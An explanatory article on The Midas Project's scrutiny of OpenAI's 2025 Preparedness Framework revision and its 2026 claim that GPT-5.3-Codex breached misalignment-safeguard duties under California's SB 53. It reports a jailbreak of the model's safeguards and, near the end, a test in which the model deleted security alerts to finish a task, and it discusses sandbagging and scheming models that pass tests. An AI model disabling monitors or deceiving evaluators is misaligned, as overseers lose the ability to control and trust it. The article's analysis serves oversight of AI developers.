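# The Midas Project on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and safety commitments

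## The Midas Project and the promises it tracks

The Midas Project is a small American nonprofit that checks whether artificial intelligence companies keep the safety promises they publish. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024 and directs it. Much of its work concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and particularly OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This document lists the dangerous abilities OpenAI tests its models for and the steps it will take if a model has them. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and a rewritten one in April 2025. Johnston objected to parts of the rewrite, and in 2026 he accused OpenAI of not following it.

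### The group and how it works

Johnston came to AI from animal advocacy. He had worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, according to his 2024 crowdfunding page, Manifund's *The Midas Project*. Campaigns in that field use a company's reputation to influence its behaviour, and he set out to do the same with AI developers. In its first months the group ran on less than $25,000 plus volunteer labour, and its largest institutional grant was $31,000. Johnston wrote that the group did not yet have a strong record of getting companies to change their practices, and that without clear signs of impact he would consider winding it down or changing course. As late as October 2025, Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, described him as the "founder and sole employee".

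The group takes no direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, or from those companies' leaders, according to its donation page, *The Midas Project*. This rule applies to OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI. The group may also decline any other gift that could reasonably compromise its independence, or appear to.

The Midas Project's main tool is Watchtower, an online log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent breaches. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article by Gallagher in the group's newsletter, describes several entries. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a policy saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply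 to a model built for coding. Another entry concerns Google, which had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. When Google released a much stronger version of its "Deep Think" mode in February 2026, the group asked whether there were new evaluations. A spokesperson first said that the tests on the older model covered the new one, then added that Google had run more.

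In both cases, The Midas Project compared a company's written promise with its conduct and asked the company to explain the difference. This method works best when the promise is as precise as xAI's.

The group also campaigns. It compiled *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance and leadership, and co-organised an open letter with seven questions about OpenAI's plan to restructure. More than 10,000 people signed the letter, according to The Midas Project's home page. Johnston separately built a web form that let people write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were already looking into the plan.

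Johnston has also argued for restraint in this kind of work. His earlier forum note, *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, criticised activists who attacked AI companies for publishing safety policies that were good but inadequate. He argued that if companies are attacked more for a weak policy than for having none, they will learn to publish nothing. He recalled from his own work on cage-free eggs that attacking the reform as meaningless had only made it harder to win. He therefore favours praising partial progress and reserving pressure for companies that lag behind. Although he later criticised OpenAI, he thinks safety policies are worth having.

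### Safety frameworks, system cards and the Seoul pledge

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. For each danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the company describes the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious and tests new models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company applies safeguards it described in advance or holds the model back. Writing the policy early spares the company from having to invent rules in the week of a launch, when a competitor's product may already be on the market.

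A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. It covers the tests OpenAI ran, the results, and the safeguards it put in place. Outsiders who want to know whether OpenAI kept to its framework mostly have to rely on the framework and the system card, both of which OpenAI writes.

Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts. The practice became an international pledge in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, OpenAI among them, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy. Its first part has five points. The companies agreed to:

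- assess the risks of their models, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how their safeguards will keep risks within those thresholds;
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all;
- keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Further points cover internal accountability and openness to the public. Two smaller provisions matter for later events. A company may change its approach, but it must say so publicly and give its reasons. A note on definitions adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

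The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), released just before the Paris summit, reaffirmed the pledge and cited the framework the company had published in December 2023. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the pledge, and METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

### The February 2025 tracker

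Johnston launched the Seoul Commitment Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the promises fell due. It gave companies letter grades, judging their policies on five components, which presumably correspond to the five points above. In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled all five components. Six companies received an F. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, so OpenAI got a B- at most. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cited the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), which listed six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short.

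The group's main criticism was that every company's risk thresholds were vague and did not cover enough, and it named OpenAI and Microsoft specifically. This is a serious fault by the pledge's own standard, because nobody can assess whether a model has crossed a threshold that the company has not clearly defined. The group also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The group reviewed OpenAI's 2023 framework two months before OpenAI replaced it.

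"Don't take the grades too seriously," Johnston wrote when he announced the tracker, which he described as "one opinionated take" on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. That caution seems right, because each grade combines many judgements about wording, and another careful reader could easily give a grade one step higher or lower. The finding that several companies had missed the deadline or published very little is much more reliable.

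### What counts as a commitment

A few days before the deadline, Meta published its first framework and Google published a revised one. Johnston reviewed both in a forum comment and picked out a sentence from each. Meta had promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". He wrote that a company might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks if it can add that proviso. The promise only requires Meta to secure its models when doing so suits Meta, which it would have done without a policy.

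In its proviso, Google argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them, so its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Johnston asked whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul commitments that let companies drop their promises if others were doing worse.

The Seoul text allows a company to revise its approach and explain why, but it contains no exception for commercial cost or rivals' behaviour. Google has a point about effectiveness, because securing a dangerous model achieves little if a competitor freely releases an equally dangerous one. That is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but a weaker one for counting a conditional statement as fulfilling a pledge that had no such condition.

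Johnston's test is whether a statement would ever make a company do something it would rather not do. He wrote that stating an intention publicly is still good, even if it fails this test, and may help lawmakers turn the practice into law later. But he wanted companies to label intentions as intentions, as he thought Anthropic had done with some of the safeguards it expected to adopt for more capable models. The test is directly relevant to OpenAI, which added a proviso about competitors to its own framework two months later.

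Johnston also questioned whether voluntary frameworks were improving at all. He saw little urgency or rigour, although many supporters of the frameworks had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety to win talent and public trust. He also complained that the policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks", whereas other supporters had seen them as a way for companies to try out practices that governments could later write into law.

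Later evidence mostly supports his view. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' documents, judged the commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. It also calculated that a company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. If the companies were competing to improve, the weaker ones would presumably have copied some of those practices. The trend was still poor in July 2026, when Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI did better than most, though. The article covered Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which placed it in the top three of nine companies, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

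### From promise to legal duty

California made safety frameworks a legal requirement for some AI developers with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve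 the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework, which it can do in a system card. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the company's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. The law has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework itself.

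Each breach carries a fine of up to $1 million, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Gallagher thinks the lower fine deters nobody, given that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. The fine is trivial at that scale, but a state lawsuit over broken safety promises would cost a company more than the fine.

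Her other, more fundamental objection is that SB 53 lists ten subjects a framework must address but lets the company decide what to say about them. The company sets its own thresholds, judges its own models against them, and can loosen the rules later if it publishes a reason. It can also choose which document to offer the state. Gallagher reports that Anthropic kept its detailed policy voluntary and wrote a less detailed one for SB 53. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended the law's open-endedness, arguing that the technology moves too fast for legislators to set good standards. Even so, the law makes Johnston's test more important, because a proviso like Meta's in a legally enforceable framework would leave the Attorney General with very little to enforce.

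### The subpoenas

In August 2025 a man brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Johnston's home in Oklahoma. OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project itself. Both subpoenas were part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

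Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas in response to a complaint from Encode, another of the nonprofits. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, quotes Kwon as wanting to know whether Encode was working with third parties who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston replied that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He wrote that OpenAI had instead demanded what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee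 and member of the public the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

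## What the April 2025 revision dropped, changed and added

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, weakened several promises made in the first. Johnston's 2026 accusations depend on the wording of the second version.

The revision hardly changed the scale of harm that counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the dollar figure but replaces "many individuals" with thousands of people killed or gravely injured.

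### When OpenAI may release a model

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every risk category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower. OpenAI restated this rule in February 2025, in its update for the Paris summit.

The 2025 framework has only two capability levels, High and Critical, and both describe what a model can do before any safeguards. High means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Critical means a model opens up a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing the model.

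The revision changed OpenAI's release rule less than *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) suggests. The article reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with High abilities if its safeguards brought the rating down to Medium. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the new rule "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but conceded that it was "not a functional change".

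The revision did change how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards work. In 2023 it planned to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the score fell. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed, and Zach Stein-Perlman agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model trained to refuse will usually refuse a plain request in a test, so its score drops, but a determined user may still get round the refusal. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI instead compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk.

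The standard for judging that report is less satisfactory. The 2023 framework defined Medium risk for every category. For biological weapons, Medium meant that a model helped existing experts make a known weapon but did not put one within reach of people with basic training. OpenAI has not defined "sufficiently minimize" in this way, and Stein-Perlman objected that the phrase would fit any level of danger. Although OpenAI's method is better, its standard is vaguer, and it is hard to name a case in which the rule would stop a release the company wanted to make.

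The chief executive, or someone they designate, still makes the final decision. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but in both versions the company's leadership can decide without it, and only the board can reverse the decision.

Stein-Perlman's overall verdict was "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them. The 2023 framework had one sentence on the problem. The new version has a section of possible safeguards, some for models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Stein-Perlman considered this a real improvement. He doubted, however, the evidence OpenAI was prepared to accept. OpenAI listed good behaviour in tests as a possible sign of alignment, but a scheming model could behave well in every test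 and do something catastrophic only rarely, after release.

### Which dangers count

OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The route to the harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, "net new" (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that doesn't meet all five criteria may become a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds.

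| Category in 2023 | Place in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological: Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological: Research Category |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: Research Categories |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
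| "Unknown unknowns" (dangers nobody has yet identified) | None |
| None | Sandbagging (underperforming in safety tests) and undermining safeguards: new Research Categories |

OpenAI said it moved nuclear weapons because it cannot fully study them without classified information, and because building one also requires fissile material, which is very hard to get. Mowshowitz accepted this but strongly disliked the change to autonomy, which OpenAI justified by saying that its account of how autonomous abilities lead to harm was not yet mature. He thought that autonomy was emerging quickly, and that a new benchmark suggested models were already close to being able to copy themselves and survive on their own.

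His argument is stronger. The 2023 framework rated a model Critical if it could "survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, so OpenAI had decided in advance how it would respond to such a model. In the 2025 framework, the "potential response" to this ability is to convert it to a Tracked Category. OpenAI would then be writing the rules after the problem had arrived, which a safety framework is supposed to prevent.

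### The removal of persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI measured persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. A Medium model could be as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece. A High model could match a "country-wide change agent" and might swing elections, while a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to make a High persuasion score its first worked example of the framework in operation. By April 2025 its recent models had reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*.

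OpenAI said it took persuasion out because many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole and because the risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised to deal with persuasion instead through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

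Several outsiders objected. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, said persuasion may be especially dangerous for some people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments.

Mowshowitz made the most detailed case. He guessed that persuasion had failed the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He thought the requirement made some sense, because society can often cope with a harm that it has time to correct. But he argued that people persuaded by a machine may not want to correct anything, and that a model with Critical persuasive power could presumably convince its testers that it had none.

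But an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found the change reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a more amorphous danger than a weapon or a cyberattack, so it makes sense to handle it through terms of service. Stein-Perlman also said the removal "seems right", although he worried somewhat about models that deceive and manipulate.

The anonymous researcher's argument works well for Medium persuasion, which OpenAI had already decided was safe to release, but less well for the higher levels. Terms of service restrain only customers who obey them or get caught, and they don't stop a model from manipulating people on its own initiative. Difficulty of testing is a weak reason for removing a category altogether, since OpenAI had the same difficulty with nuclear weapons and made them a Research Category. It could have done the same with persuasion,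 and it brought manipulation back as a risk category in 2026.

### The competitor clause

The 2023 framework had no exception for what rivals do. The 2025 framework has a section called "Marginal risk", which applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on four conditions:

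- it has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this;
- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show that they are.

Press accounts left out most of this. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model "if a rival AI lab had already released a similar model." The clause does cover Critical systems, but it applies only if the rival released its model without comparable safeguards. Their paraphrase also omits all four conditions. They quoted a one-sentence version of the clause as a line from the framework, but it comes from OpenAI's announcement, where the next sentence gives the conditions.

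A news story from the same week, *OpenAI says it could 'adjust' AI model safeguards* (2025), reported that if a rival released a threatening model, OpenAI "could do the same" after confirming that the risks had changed. The fourth condition rules that out because it requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the rival. The Decoder came closest to describing this condition, noting that overall risk must not rise.

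Still, the four conditions are less strict than they look. OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it is easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has almost none. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a dangerous model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without invoking the competitor clause or telling anyone.

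Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, was among those who saw the clause as an invitation to a race to the bottom. He told Goldman and Kahn that it showed none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman, who are usually hard on OpenAI, were more favourable. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, restricting one more source of it achieves little, and both liked the requirement to admit the change publicly. Mowshowitz also wanted OpenAI to name the offending company and have a trusted third party confirm that its own safeguards were stronger. Stein-Perlman did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but he thought a promise to publish the evidence was better than none.

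Johnston does not appear to have commented on the clause when it came out. His complaint about Google's proviso two months earlier presumably applies to OpenAI's clause too. But OpenAI's clause is considerably better, because OpenAI set conditions and promised to acknowledge any change publicly, while Google did neither.

### Weaker promises about testing

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually for a particular purpose. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, to find the worst a model could do. A general-purpose model might do poorly at planning a biological attack but much better after extra training in virology, which someone who stole the model could provide.

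The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to less. OpenAI will test a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. The framework mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI should do if it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which would let anyone download and retrain it. Without fine-tuning, the tests will show what the model already knows but not what it could quickly learn.

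Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, spotted the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still "overall happy" to see an update, which he noted nobody had strictly required. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning promise. The revision removed a clear sentence that critics could hold against the company, but if Stein-Perlman is right, it also brought the text into line with what OpenAI was doing.

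OpenAI also loosened its promise on how often it tests. In 2023 it promised to run its evaluations continually, before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) more than doubled. The 2025 framework has no compute trigger and requires tests before the release of every model it covers, but during development only if OpenAI's forecasts justify them. A model adapted from one that stayed below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have risen significantly.

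The Safety Advisory Group may now clear a model on automated tests alone if it stays below preset scores. OpenAI calls these tests "scalable evaluations", which software can run quickly on every new model, and distinguishes them from "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI said it needs tests that can keep up because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. That is a fair reason to have automated tests, but not to rely on them alone when a result is close. Mowshowitz called doing so "super unwise", partly because a model might be underperforming on purpose.

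The week before the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed that such accounts were fair and said the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The 2023 framework stated that qualified, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's test results. OpenAI now promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a release warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because he thought OpenAI had ignored the audit promise too.

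### What OpenAI's change list left out

The 2025 framework ends with a list of twelve key changes. It openly mentions the removal of persuasion, the move of nuclear risks, the new concern with rivals' releases, and a lower priority for safety drills, which the 2023 framework had wanted at least once a year. But Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the list, and a comparison of the two texts bears him out. It does not mention that OpenAI had dropped:

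- the promise to test versions fine-tuned for misuse;
- the promise of continual tests, including after each doubling of effective compute;
- the promise of independent audits;
- the search for "unknown unknowns" as a standing part of the framework;
- the monthly risk report to the company's leadership and board.

The revision does "provide more detail" on how OpenAI will draw out a model's full abilities, as stated in the item on testing methods. But it also narrows the promise on fine-tuning, which a reader would not guess from that item.

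OpenAI's explanation for dropping Low and Medium is also odd. According to the list, those levels were "not operationally involved" in its work under the framework. But OpenAI had told readers two months earlier that it could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below. OpenAI may have meant that this limit had never held back a release, but then it should have said so.

The list also omits the team that did the work. The 2023 framework assigned testing, forecasting and reporting to a dedicated Preparedness team. Obsolete reported that the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role weeks before the revision. A spokesperson said OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

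### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

The day before the revision, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. OpenAI said it would not publish a separate one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Obsolete pointed out that the model was significantly better at coding and following instructions than GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

OpenAI could give the same answer under the new framework. It covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates only if their abilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI does not define "frontier", and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Because OpenAI chose not to write a report on GPT-4.1, outsiders could not check whether the model posed a severe risk. It may well have posed none, since a model can be better at coding than its predecessor and still fall far short of High. Miranda Bogen,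 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

### The charter's pledge to assist a rival

The Midas Project does not seem to have published an assessment of the revised framework in 2025. Its work on OpenAI that year was mainly about the company's restructuring, and the OpenAI safety promises it brought up were mostly older and broader than anything in the framework.

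*The OpenAI Files* (2025), which the group produced with the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog, accused OpenAI of avoiding transparency and giving safety a lower priority as it raced to sell new models. It quoted Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and wrote on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." It also documented exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. These agreements are good evidence of secrecy, which matters for safety because former staff are among the few people who can contradict OpenAI's account of its own testing, but they don't show whether OpenAI followed its framework. At the launch, Johnston focused on the company's legal form, saying in a press release from The Tech Oversight Project (2025) that OpenAI's nonprofit structure created "a fiduciary duty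 to humanity".

The open letter that the group helped organise appeared on 4 August 2025. Its first signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, according to Encode (2025). One of the letter's questions was whether OpenAI would stand by a pledge in its 2018 charter. In the charter, OpenAI warned of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would leave no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, the company wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project."

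This promise is far more demanding than anything in the Preparedness Framework, since keeping it could mean giving up the business. It is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. The competitor clause, by contrast, allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

Not For Private Gain, the campaign whose lead authors had co-organised the letter, said in its *November update* that the pledge survived the restructuring along with the rest of the charter. In April 2026, however, OpenAI published a new statement of principles that did not mention stepping aside for a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

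## The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks with little help. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its 2025 framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the case might become the law's first test.

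The group's argument had four steps:

1. The High rating triggered a requirement for misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that itself deceives, sabotages or evades control.
2. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.
3. OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying the model lacked long-range autonomy, because it could not establish that.
4. If the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

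### The rating and the safeguards attached to it

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests of this: solving hacking puzzles, breaking into web applications, and attacking simulated networks from start to finish, a test called Cyber Range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. It did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first two but completed 80% of the Cyber Range scenarios, up from 53%.

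OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. It could not rule this out, however, so it applied the rating as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards". In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had listed four measures for a model with this rating:

- security controls, which protect the model against theft and tampering;
- safeguards against misuse, for external deployment;
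- safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment;
- contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

OpenAI described its misuse safeguards at length. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up automated monitors to check conversations, and required identity checks from customers who often used the riskier functions. The UK AI Security Institute developed a "universal jailbreak", a reusable way of getting past these safeguards, in about ten hours. But The Midas Project's complaint concerned the third item on the list.

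That item deals with OpenAI's own use of a model. A company that lets a model skilled at hacking work inside its systems has to consider whether the model could break out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) or switch off the software that monitors it. A breach of this rule would have begun when OpenAI's staff started using the model on a large scale, although news coverage tied the dispute to the model's public release.

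The system card largely confirms the group's position on the second step. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check actions before the model carried them out. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, but argued that it did not need to meet that standard for this model.

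### Two readings of the rule

OpenAI made this defence in a note in the system card, saying it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for internal use of every model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

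| Text | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|
| 2025 framework, on the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
| 2025 framework, on the safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for large-scale internal deployment |
| System card, February 2026 | These safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

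The phrase OpenAI quoted does appear in the framework, but in the description of the danger. The requirement, in the next column of the same table, does not include that condition.

The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading some support. The column of requirements is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard presumably addresses a risk in the column beside it, and the only risk there that involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy. The framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had made a Research Category in 2025, also supports this reading slightly. It gives a "misalignment" safeguards report as the response when a model is High in any Tracked Category. If OpenAI had to produce that report for every High model, it would have had to produce one for each model it had already rated High in biology, yet the biology requirements do not mention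 misalignment. The entry makes more sense if autonomy triggers the report.

An appendix to the framework points the other way, and I think more strongly.

OpenAI listed five claims in the appendix, any of which could help show that it had dealt with the danger from a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which is supported by evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI has to demonstrate it. The claim would be useless if the requirement covered only models that already had long-range autonomy. OpenAI called the appendix illustrative, but it still shows how the company expected the requirement to work.

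Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, also rejected OpenAI's account. He wrote that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan or updating the plan before the release. "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me," he added, in a post that Nolan quoted. Calvin was not neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before. But Mowshowitz and Adler, who had both examined the 2025 revision closely, also found the wording unambiguous, according to Gallagher.

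The critics' reading fits the text better, though OpenAI's is a believable account of what the company meant. The choice between them matters less than it seems, because under either reading OpenAI needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

### Evidence on the model's autonomy

The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack. This includes tricking people when the attack requires it.

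OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies. It named one, TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Without a threshold, it is unclear what score would have led them to conclude otherwise.

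The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. One well-known measure is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. According to Aigazine, METR put GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly 6.5 hours.

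These numbers make the group's concern harder to dismiss, but they do not show that the model had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense. A model might manage several hours of programming and still fail at a cyberattack that defenders are trying to stop. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models and thought it unlikely to copy itself and escape human control.

OpenAI's system card contains more direct evidence, some of it awkward for the company. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off security alerts that stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. Disabling a monitoring system is close to the behavior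 the misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent, although here the model was attacking a simulated network on its testers' instructions.

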